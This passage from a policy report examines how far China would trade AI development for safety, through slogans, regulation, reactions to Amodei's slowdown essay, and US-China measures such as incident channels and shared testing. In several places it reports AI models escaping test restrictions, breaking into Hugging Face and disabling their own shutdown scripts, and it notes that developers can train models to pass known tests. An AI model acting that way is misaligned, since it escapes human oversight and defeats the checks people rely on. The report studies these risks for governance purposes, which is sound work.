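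Some Chinese commentators reject more than a complete halt. In September, Caixin ran an editorial whose headline recommended holding firm to safety limits instead of calling for a slowdown. Hu concluded that both ignoring safety and paying too much attention to it seemed unwise. He Tao was more sympathetic to the scientists and executives who had issued warnings, and compared them to people who want AI to wear a seat belt rather than slam on the brakes. But He Tao included Dario Amodei of Anthropic in this group, even though Amodei had explicitly asked governments and companies to slow down. The comparison made Amodei's warning easier for Chinese readers to accept, but left out his call to slow down, which would require China to give something up.

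### A plea to regulators

Zhou Hongyi's use of the idea seems to fit the fourth meaning. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reported that in March 2025 he asked for flexible regulation of large models, with some tolerance for "hallucinations", the false statements that models make with confidence. He didn't want regulators to restrict models' creativity merely to improve accuracy. If falling behind is the biggest risk, delaying a chatbot over a few mistakes makes China less secure.

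Zhou made this request at a good moment. In their Carnegie Endowment study of how Chinese AI policy alternates between control and growth, Singer and Sheehan describe a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a "Catch-Up Era" of looser rules that lasted until early 2025. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then left Beijing unsure how tightly to regulate an industry that had less catching up to do, so people who wanted the rules to stay loose had good reason to argue for that.

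But Zhou and Gong can't give orders to regulators. If a Politburo member used the slogan, officials across the country might take it as an instruction to approve products faster. When a scientist or company founder uses it, it is closer to a request to the government than a statement of government policy.

Even if a call for lighter regulation were an instruction from the top, it would be weak evidence about the priority claim. Many of the rules that AI companies find burdensome concern what chatbots may say. Beijing could relax those and still forbid companies to release a model that copies itself onto other people's servers. It could also relax rules at home while negotiating limits with Washington, because its companies would then have less reason to fear losing ground to American ones.

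### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

Zeng Yi's *People's Daily* interview of January 2026 is the clearest published Chinese argument on the other side. According to the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng distinguished artificial general intelligence, which he regards as a tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and might have thoughts they couldn't understand. He argued that a superintelligence would be so capable that even a slight difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

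Zeng doubts that current methods would prevent this. Developers now teach models human values largely by having people rate their answers, and he expects that method to fail for superintelligence. He wants such a system to develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, which nobody yet knows how to achieve. At the July forum he said his team had catalogued 176 types of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, which means many risks may not have appeared yet.

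Zeng therefore wants safety to be the first priority for superintelligence. He says that developers shouldn't lower safety guardrails because they worry about a model's capabilities, and that it is better to "slow down a bit" than to chase quick success and end up in an irreversible situation. Unlike the slogan, this is about giving something up, though "a bit" doesn't specify how much. Zeng also thinks that the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development, and China is one of them.

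Zeng had already told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, in 2023 that a six-month pause on the largest models was necessary because companies were rushing to build them and few could explain how they would prevent the risks. He thought six months would be too short to solve the problem, but much better than nothing. The Party newspaper was publishing a view he had held for years, so the interview isn't a sign that leaders had asked someone to prepare the public for a slowdown.

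But it is a reason to doubt that the slogan is official doctrine. If the Party required everyone to say that not developing is the greatest insecurity, the *People's Daily* would be unlikely to publish the view that developers should slow down.

Gong was talking about AI in general and Zeng about superintelligence, so their positions are also less opposed than they look. China could put AI into every factory and hospital, as Gong might wish, and still delay the systems that Zeng fears. Zeng supported his view by citing the Party's standing formula, which *China Daily* translated as the coordination of development and "safety", although other translators usually choose "security". If advocates of slowing down can cite the formula as easily as advocates of development, we can't use it to predict what China would do when it has to choose.

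### What a slogan can prove

Officials can repeat the slogan whether or not they would accept a joint slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of those who would accept one say it, and 90% of those who would refuse. An outsider who thought a particular official was 50% likely to accept should lower that estimate only to about 47% after hearing the slogan. If the official had instead said that China would refuse even a verified three-month joint pause, the estimate should fall much further, because few people willing to accept a slowdown would say that.

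Slogans are better evidence of change than of a ranking. The Center for Strategic Translation points out that in Leninist systems, struggles over policy often take the form of struggles over slogans. The Center could trace the rise of security under Xi because the same phrase moved from speeches on foreign affairs in 2014 to the main economic plan in 2021, while some officials kept using the old wording. Gong's headline and Zeng's interview show that people in China can disagree in public about how fast to develop AI, but they aren't comparable evidence because neither man was writing a plan that officials have to carry out.

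If the Party put the slogan in a five-year plan, it would be reasonable to conclude that development had become a higher priority. Officials would still have to decide whether delaying a single model by three months counted as "not developing".

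## What China's choices show about its ranking

Some of the party-state's decisions about AI have also cost its companies a good deal. These decisions are better evidence about the priority claim than slogans, but only if we know what China gave up in each case and which danger it was addressing. If a government delays a chatbot because it might discuss Tiananmen Square, it gives something up to control political speech, not to prevent runaway AI.

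### Putting AI to work

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread the use of AI across the economy. Singer and Sheehan, in their Carnegie Endowment study, trace the name to a 2024 economic conference and call the early version a "policy meme" that provinces could turn into their own plans. The northern province of Liaoning, for example, set a target of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for its AI industry by 2027.

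The national targets are much larger. A text published by Fudan University commits China to a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. Meng reports that AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, when the five-year plan ends. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers already use AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a *Global Times* article by Chen and Gu (2026).

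These are serious commitments to development, but they mostly depend on using AI widely rather than building the most powerful AI. Some Chinese hotels, for example, use a DeepSeek model for customer service, which doesn't require a model that can improve itself. China could therefore pursue AI Plus and still agree to delay its strongest models, though better models would make the programme easier to carry out. The guidelines also have a safety clause, and Chen and Gu note that its monitoring and emergency systems are much the same as those Xi called for at the Politburo in April 2025.

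AI Plus may matter more because people will come to depend on it. Officials in Liaoning who have promised a 100-billion-yuan AI industry would have reason to object to a slowdown, even if it applied only to a few laboratories in other provinces.

China's enthusiasm for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Yet Chen and Gu begin their account of China's progress in governing AI by celebrating the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was then the largest open-weight model. The Global Times boasts in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones.

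The state has adopted DeepSeek's models as well as praising them. Singer and Sheehan describe local governments and state-owned companies hurrying to do so in 2025 despite heavy debts. Free models are attractive because many provinces can afford to adapt one, but none could afford to train a leading model of its own.

Openness has some safety benefits too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, The Straits Times reported. But no one can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A government that thought the next large model might well escape control would want to keep at least that one off the internet. China's conduct is therefore fairly good evidence that its leaders don't consider today's models that dangerous, though they might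 still fear later ones and plan to change the policy in time.

### When Beijing tightens and loosens

Singer and Sheehan's main finding is that Beijing loosens its control over AI when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. A broad crackdown on technology companies followed. The authorities halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, which gave leaders reason to think it could withstand the crackdown.

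The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended this confidence, and China's economic growth fell to about 3% that year. The following April, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required companies to guarantee that all their training data and model outputs were true and accurate, which is impossible. Scholars objected publicly, and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private. The final rules, issued in July 2023, were much milder, and China put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law. The government still favored a lighter approach in 2024, when Premier Li Qiang called for a "relaxed environment" for the AI industry, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024).

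Singer and Sheehan report that Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI scholar, used the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity as the title of an analysis of the softened rules. They describe the phrase as common in Party circles. The slogan is therefore older and more widespread than Gong Ke's interview suggests, but this doesn't show that Xi has used it.

The crackdown is good evidence that Chinese leaders don't always put growth first. They deliberately destroyed billions in commercial value to gain power over large companies and over what people read. Singer and Sheehan conclude that content control became the top aim of China's AI rules in those years. The crackdown doesn't show whether leaders would give up as much, or far less, to keep AI under human control.

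Some restrictions even serve China's effort to compete in AI. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and that provincial officials screened the company's potential investors. These measures make it harder for DeepSeek to hire people and raise money, but they seem intended to keep valuable secrets in China.

This pattern rests on only a few changes of direction since 2017, and feeling behind may not explain all of the loosening. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may also have decided that chatbots were less threatening than they first thought. A chatbot's forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If so, regulators relaxed partly because they saw less danger, and they might tighten again if some other danger came to seem greater.

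The pattern also doesn't clearly predict what would happen after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when Chinese AI looked strong but the economy looked weak. In 2026 regulators wrote more specific rules for AI agents even though American models still led. This doesn't fit the pattern well unless the new rules required little of Chinese companies.

### What safety measures cost companies

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad. It imposed no binding requirements on developers and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not seem set up to test advanced models itself.

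CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, and its listed address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University. Some of its members test models for political problems as well as for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons. Another member mainly promotes industry, and Singer and colleagues wonder whether it was included to balance the people concerned with safety. They think the government backs CnAISDA mostly because it wants a part in global discussions. The association may still help worried scientists persuade officials, but its existence is very weak evidence for the priority claim, because China gave up little to create it.

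In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued further-reaching guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reported that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside software flaws and tampering with an agent's training data.

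These rules come closer than any of China's others to addressing loss of control as this report defines it, because people need these abilities to correct or stop an AI that acts against their intentions. But "operational loss of control" could also describe an ordinary malfunction, such as a shopping agent that keeps placing the same order.

Companies have to spend some engineers' time on these safeguards, but they would probably build many of them anyway. A bank, for example, would want its staff to be able to interrupt a payment agent. The guidelines are also meant to promote agents, and "innovation-driven growth" is among their basic principles. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they limit how capable an agent may be or delay its release. They are a sensible precaution that requires little sacrifice, so a government might adopt them whether it was slightly or extremely worried.

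A new law could demand much more. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said China would accelerate the legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The law has no text yet, so it does not restrict companies. The Party had also called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, but Singer and Sheehan write that months passed with no clear sign of a government-connected institution for it.

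The planning commission's job is economic growth, and it gained influence over AI policy in 2023, when leaders wanted new rules to do less damage to business. Its pledge could mean that even the planners now accept the need for safety standards, or that they intend to keep the standards' cost to business low.

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | What companies have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, 2022–23 | Party control of information | Some freedom to design their products; approval and labelling work |
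| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Mostly political and other forbidden content | A lot of compliance work, including audits of answers on sensitive topics |
| Labels on AI-generated content, from September 2025 | Deception and control of content | A little engineering |
| CnAISDA, 2025 | Catastrophic risks, mainly in talks abroad | Almost nothing |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Agents that malfunction, get hacked or misbehave | Some engineering, much of it useful to customers |
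| Pledge of legislation, November 2026 | Safety in general | Nothing yet |

China's content rules burden AI companies the most, while the measures most relevant to loss of control are the least demanding. This is evidence that leaders would not yet give up a lot of development for a little protection from runaway AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because China's censors had decades of practice before chatbots appeared, and nobody has comparable experience with models that resist shutdown. Regulators may not know which burdensome rule would work.

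### The replies to Amodei

The clearest test so far came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the models that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take longer over each advance, not to stop training models, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

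Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

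Amodei asked China for nothing in the first two steps and made it no definite offer in the third. He also said that a coordinated slowdown could preserve America's lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that he wanted Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. A Chinese leader who badly wanted a joint slowdown could still have rejected his plan.

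Within two days, the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI. Its editorial accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The argument is self-serving, but the newspaper treats loss of control as a real risk and objects only to the American remedy. Its news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quoted an expert who called Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world "hostile" and "groundless".

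Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in his first answer, on 14 September, that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the governance of AI. Foreign commentators took this as a dismissal of warnings about AI, but he may have been accusing Amodei of spreading fear of China. Xinhua reported that Guo was responding to events that included Amodei's argument about the danger of a Chinese advantage.

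The next day, a reporter asked Guo to elaborate, and his second answer was much milder. In the Chinese text Yicai published, he repeated Xi's July sentence about loss of control. He said China gave equal weight to development and security, and pointed to the safety framework regulators had released the day before. He added that a few countries or companies would struggle to find an effective solution on their own, and asked for one that all countries would help write, with the United Nations as the main channel.

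Guo didn't say whether China would slow down. His remark about a few countries or companies is a fair objection to a plan drawn up by one American executive. It would also be a convenient way to postpone any limit for years, since nearly two hundred governments rarely agree quickly. His answer is consistent with a government that would accept an equal slowdown and with one that would never accept any.

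The *Science and Technology Daily* took a third approach on 1 October, treating the matter as an American argument. Hu described the July letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories called for government control over the pace of automated AI research, and the Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone within ten years. On the other side, Hu cited Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called the choice between safety and speed false, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said the talk of extinction was closer to science fiction than science. Hu took the incidents seriously and didn't call the slowdown a plot, but quoted no Chinese expert and didn't discuss whether Chinese companies should slow down.

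The *Global Times* returned to the subject on 18 September with a more interesting argument. If Anthropic believed that AI should slow down, its reporters wrote, it would behave accordingly. Instead it was buying enormous amounts of computing power and preparing to raise $100 billion from investors. This is the same test that outsiders apply to China's warnings, and it is no more conclusive for a company that would be slowing down alone. (Anthropic did pause some of its training that month.)

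None of these replies is good evidence that China would refuse a fair joint slowdown, because nobody with the power to offer one had done so. On 14 September President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the quarrel over the essay didn't prevent smaller-scale cooperation. The replies count against the more optimistic idea that Chinese leaders were frightened enough to welcome almost any slowdown. A government that frightened might have overlooked the insults and asked Amodei's supporters for better terms.

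### Speeding up to feel the risk

Eric Xu (徐直军), Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the frankest reply to the American calls when a journalist asked him about them on 17 September. According to the version Huawei released, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), Xu said that American developers had more computing power, so perhaps only they knew how complex their models were, and people in China might feel the risks less strongly. He said Chinese developers needed to speed up until they reached the level where they could feel the risks too, and then they might share the Americans' view.

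Reuters' headline, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), left out the end of Xu's answer, where he said he had always believed in balancing AI development against managing its risks.

The premise has some merit. People tend to worry more about a danger they have seen for themselves, and Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that a researcher at Oxford agreed that Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive the risks American ones describe. But acting on Xu's conclusion would be dangerous, because a company can perceive the danger in its own model only after building it. Chinese developers can also learn from other people's accidents, as the drafters of China's safety framework have done.

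Chinese AI may not be far from the danger either. Thorbecke cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese scientists use different words for it. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's chief executive, warns that agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way.

Xu also has a commercial interest in the answer, because Huawei sells AI chips. At the same event, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*, he said Huawei couldn't yet make enough AI equipment to meet Chinese demand and was expanding production. Huang, who also sells chips, claimed that month that nobody in China talks about AI doom, though Zeng Yi had done so in the *People's Daily* in January. Neither Xu nor Huang speaks for the Chinese government, so Xu's remark is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.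 It may describe a common attitude in the industry, and companies that hold it would lobby against a slowdown.

If Xu is right that fear grows with capability, the priority claim could become truer as Chinese models improve. Leaders would also have a stronger position to protect by then, and might be less willing to risk it.

### After Kimi K3

Kimi K3's escape from its test restrictions in August 2026 gave Chinese regulators an occasion to act against one of their own companies. (Accounts differ on who ran the test.)

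The Straits Times mentioned the test in its September article on how China was preparing for loss of control, but neither that article nor Thorbecke's column two weeks later describes a response to it from Chinese regulators. Neither mentions a Chinese model that the authorities have held back over loss of control. Regulators may still have acted, since they can instruct a company in private and Moonshot would have little reason to announce it.

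By 13 August anyone could download Kimi K3, so an alarmed regulator couldn't have done much about the copies people already had. It could still have told Moonshot to fix the version on its own servers, or to test the next model before releasing it. The regulator wouldn't need a new law to hold a model back. Companies already register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, which accepted 238 in 2024. Its staff audit how models answer politically sensitive questions, and could add a test of whether a model obstructs attempts to shut it down.

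If such a test delayed a popular model by three months, it would be much stronger evidence for the priority claim than the agent guidelines are. The reason for the delay would matter, though. Singer and Sheehan thought DeepSeek's R2 model might be late because the company couldn't get enough advanced chips, and a delay like that wouldn't be evidence of anyone's priorities.

The United States has a similar gap in its record. The training pauses Hu described were decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are some evidence of what those companies would give up, but they don't show what the US government would.

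### Choices that China hasn't had to make

Nobody can tell from China's choices so far whether its leaders would give up an advantage to prevent uncontrollable AI. They have never had a clear lead that they could lose by holding back a model, and Washington has never offered to slow down if China did.

Outsiders can learn little about how much a trailing country fears losing control of AI from what it does, because even a fearful one would achieve little by holding back alone. By the thresholds that Roussel and colleagues calculated for a trailing state, one that thought loss of control 5 times as bad as winning safely is good would pause only if its rival did too. Today it would build data centres, praise its own models and complain about American proposals, exactly as a state with no fear would. But it would accept a joint pause, which the fearless state would reject.

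Chinese statements are consistent with the first kind of state. Vice-Premier Ding's warning about competition, included in MIRI's collection, is one that someone who wanted a joint slowdown might well give. But such warnings are easy to give without acting on them, so they don't make this possibility likely.

Chip shortages make China's conduct still harder to interpret. China has trouble getting enough advanced chips, so some of its slowness is involuntary and is not evidence of restraint. Rushing to use the chips it has doesn't necessarily show contempt for safety either, since a country that expects to lose access to chips has reason to hurry anyway.

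China's record rules out only the extremes. Its leaders probably don't think today's models are about to escape, since they let companies give those models away, and they are willing to give up something for safety, since they issued the agent guidelines. The record is consistent with almost every position in between that matters for an agreement with the United States, from being willing to slow down for a year on equal terms to refusing to slow down for a week.

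A Chinese company taking the lead in AI would reveal more about China's priorities. If the pattern that Singer and Sheehan describe holds, Chinese leaders would then feel confident enough to tighten control, and outsiders could see whether they targeted dangerous abilities or only content.

The other is an American pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei rejected a pause in his November follow-up, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pause would be risky for the United States, but it would give Chinese leaders a choice they have not yet faced. If they used the time only to catch up and refused to negotiate, that would be far stronger evidence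 against the priority claim than the *Global Times*'s September coverage.

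## Cooperation that asks neither side to give up much

An American pause would force a hard choice on Chinese leaders, but most of the cooperation the two governments have discussed would not. They have talked about setting up an emergency hotline, reporting AI incidents, exchanging testing methods, and keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. Shared definitions belong on the list too, because they would make the other measures work better. Each measure has its own argument for cooperating, and most of these arguments hold even if Chinese leaders worry only a little about losing control of AI and intend to develop it as fast as they can.

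### Hotlines and incident reports

The argument for a crisis hotline has four premises:

1. An accident involving AI could look like an attack by the other government.
2. Neither government wants to fight over an accident.
3. A quick conversation could clear up the mistake.
4. A phone line, with people to answer it, costs very little.

None of the four premises involves an AI that people can't switch off. A Chinese bank's AI agent might misread an instruction and flood an American payment network with requests, and officials in Washington might take this for sabotage. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that two distrustful powers could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. A leader who considers loss of control science fiction could still accept all four premises, so the case for the hotline doesn't depend on the fear claim or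 the priority claim.

Incident reports ask for more, because a government has to volunteer bad news about its own companies. The argument for them is that:

1. An incident in one country can spread to the other, or teach it how to avoid the next one.
2. Each government would gain more from the other's reports than it would lose by sending its own.
3. Each will keep reporting as long as the other does.

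How much fear this requires depends on the incident. If criminals use a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, a dislike of hackers is reason enough to exchange information, even if both the fear claim and the priority claim are false. If a model has disabled its own shutdown script, a government will probably report it only if it is at least modestly afraid of such behaviour. It must also be willing to give up a little, perhaps by accepting some embarrassment and disclosing a few technical details, on condition that the other side reports too.

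In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel that could serve either purpose. Trump and Xi had decided in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI, according to a Foreign Ministry statement on the Chinese government's website. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held preparatory talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed greater transparency and a system for the two governments to notify each other of significant incidents.

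The visit ended on 25 September, and both governments had published the results by the next day. The state broadcaster CCTV carried the Chinese list of eight points, which also covers drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The seventh point sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents", in the English of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American fact sheet has much the same terms, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

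Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Transparency is also missing from the Chinese list. China may have accepted the easy part of the American proposal and refused the part that required it to give something up, though Washington may equally have dropped that part.

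In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the AI talks by saying the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. He did not mention runaway models. Xi did speak at the White House of keeping AI under human control, but the talks would make sense even to a government concerned only about misuse and abuse.

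### Tests and definitions

The case for exchanging testing methods assumes that each country's testers know ways to catch bad behaviour that the other's don't, that a poorly tested model in either country endangers both, and that engineers can share a test without sharing the model. If the test is for resistance to shutdown, Beijing would accept the second assumption only if it feared uncontrollable AI. Otherwise it would have little reason to help American companies find such behaviour. It would also have to be willing to give up a little advantage, since the exchange takes engineers' time and may teach a rival something. For ordinary faults, such as an agent that pays the same bill twice, commercial interest is enough reason to exchange tests.

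Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This American forecast doesn't show that any Chinese tester has since shared anything.

China and the United States could agree on shared definitions even if China doesn't fear uncontrollable AI and wouldn't give up an advantage to prevent it. Confusion over terms is a nuisance to both sides, and agreeing on a word doesn't oblige either to slow down. Even so, the two governments have not agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese list uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence.

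This is harmless, because everyone knows what the talks are about. A disagreement over "loss of control" would matter more. If one side meant a model that nobody can shut down and the other meant any system that weakens human judgement, they could agree to the same wording but expect different reports. The word *anquan* creates a similar problem, since a Chinese official could honestly classify a politically awkward chatbot as an AI *anquan* incident.

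### Human control over nuclear weapons

An AI that misread a radar signal could start a war that would ruin both countries. Leaders are unlikely to want a machine to decide whether to go to war, and those who guard their own authority have a further reason to keep that decision. If so, a country that promises to keep humans in charge of it gives up almost nothing. China would have reason to make this promise even if it did not fear losing control of AI and would not give up an advantage to prevent that, because a perfectly obedient AI could also misread the radar.

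*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) recounts that China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, with modest results. The most significant step came that November, when Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems, but this matters less than it would for a promise that required a real sacrifice, because neither has much to gain by cheating.

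Both countries would give up more if the promise covered everything around the launch decision, because AI might help officers sort through satellite images or spot a missile sooner. Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and recommends that the two countries agree on red lines instead.

Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule for "major military actions". Taken literally, the broad version might forbid drones from choosing targets after they lose contact with their operators, and an army that planned to rely on such drones would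 give up a lot.

The official Chinese account doesn't confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, the agreement is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation.

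### Why "development first" doesn't rule these out

| Measure | A danger that would justify it | Which claims it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | A conflict over a misunderstood accident | Neither |
| Incident reports | Hacking, faults or escaped models | Neither for hacking and faults; both, in a weak form, for escaped models |
| Exchange of testing methods | Unreliable or uncontrollable models | Neither for ordinary faults; both, in a weak form, for loss of control |
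| Shared definitions | Confusion in talks and reports | Neither |
| Human control over nuclear launch | A launch by mistake | Neither |

Chinese leaders could agree to everything in the table even if the critics are right that they choose development whenever it seriously conflicts with safety. Each measure would take at most a few engineers' time away from training a model.

The United States also puts advantage first, and this has not stopped it from cooperating in this way. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned early in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Later that month he worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials. Trump agreed to the channel, though he had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

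Even a barely worried government would accept a phone line, so Beijing's agreement to one is very weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown.

### Wanting to write the rules

China also wants a part in writing the world's rules for AI, and people often mistake this for fear or for willingness to make sacrifices. A restaurant owner may join the town's hygiene committee because she worries about food poisoning, or only to make sure that the new rules don't close her kitchen, so her attendance doesn't show which motive she has.

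China's wish to help shape global AI rules is easy to document. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative said that all countries should be able to take part in governing AI (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*), and it supported talks on a new institution under the United Nations. After the September summit, Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that the dialogue with Washington would give global AI governance "twin-engine" leadership. A commentary from China Economic Net expressed hope that the two countries would use the dialogue to build global rules. It lists the risks as false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious use, so its author may want the rules without worrying much about runaway AI.

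This wish alone gives China a reason to attend talks, help define terms, sign general declarations and send experts to a UN body. It also gives China some reason to keep promises that demand little of it, because breaking a rule it helped write would be embarrassing. *Qiushi*'s advice to begin with low-sensitivity subjects would suit a government that wanted only this. But the wish can't explain why China would accept a rule that required it to give up a lot, and it might even make China refuse a good rule that other countries had written.

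The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security may be an example of cooperation that requires few concessions. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

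China was absent from the Call, even though joining would have required little of it. It evidently doesn't object to every kind of alert, since it had agreed to an incident channel with Washington six weeks earlier. It may have disliked the outside testing, or preferred the United Nations to a French initiative. The United States was absent too, so it is hard to draw a conclusion about China in particular. Ten days after the signing, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

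A signature wouldn't have proved much either. In 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced AI, and both kept building more advanced AI afterward.

### Unanswered calls, useful tests and talks for show

A hotline works only if the other side answers. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, Thorbecke recalls, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. The same could easily happen with AI, because we should expect a country to be less willing to use the line when it has something to explain than when it is the victim. China had something to explain in 2023, and would again if a Chinese model got into American servers. If an American model got into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have every reason to call.

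A phone line can be worth having even if the other side doesn't always answer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the line had a benefit of 1 unit and a downside of 0.5. If the other side answered 60% of the time, the expected benefit would be 0.6, which is still more than the downside. The two governments could make an answer more likely by naming the people on duty and making a test call every month, so that answering became routine and nobody in Beijing had to ask permission during a crisis.

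Thorbecke also objects that the channel works only after something has gone wrong, and would prefer that companies and researchers exchange information directly. That would be useful, but late warnings also have some value, because a model that has escaped in one country may take hours or days to do its worst damage in another, and a report on one accident can prevent the next.

Exchanging tests carries a different risk, because a good test can help the rival build better AI. A test of how well a model breaks into computers gives engineers a score they can try to raise. A method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell. A developer who knows the exact questions can also train a model to pass without making it safer.

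These are good reasons to be selective, but they don't rule out every exchange. A procedure for checking whether a model tampers with its shutdown script would give a rival little it could sell or use as a weapon. Testers could share the procedure and keep the test questions secret. Some of this knowledge is already public. TC260 released its September framework in English as well as Chinese, so American engineers can read its account of models that disabled their shutdown scripts.

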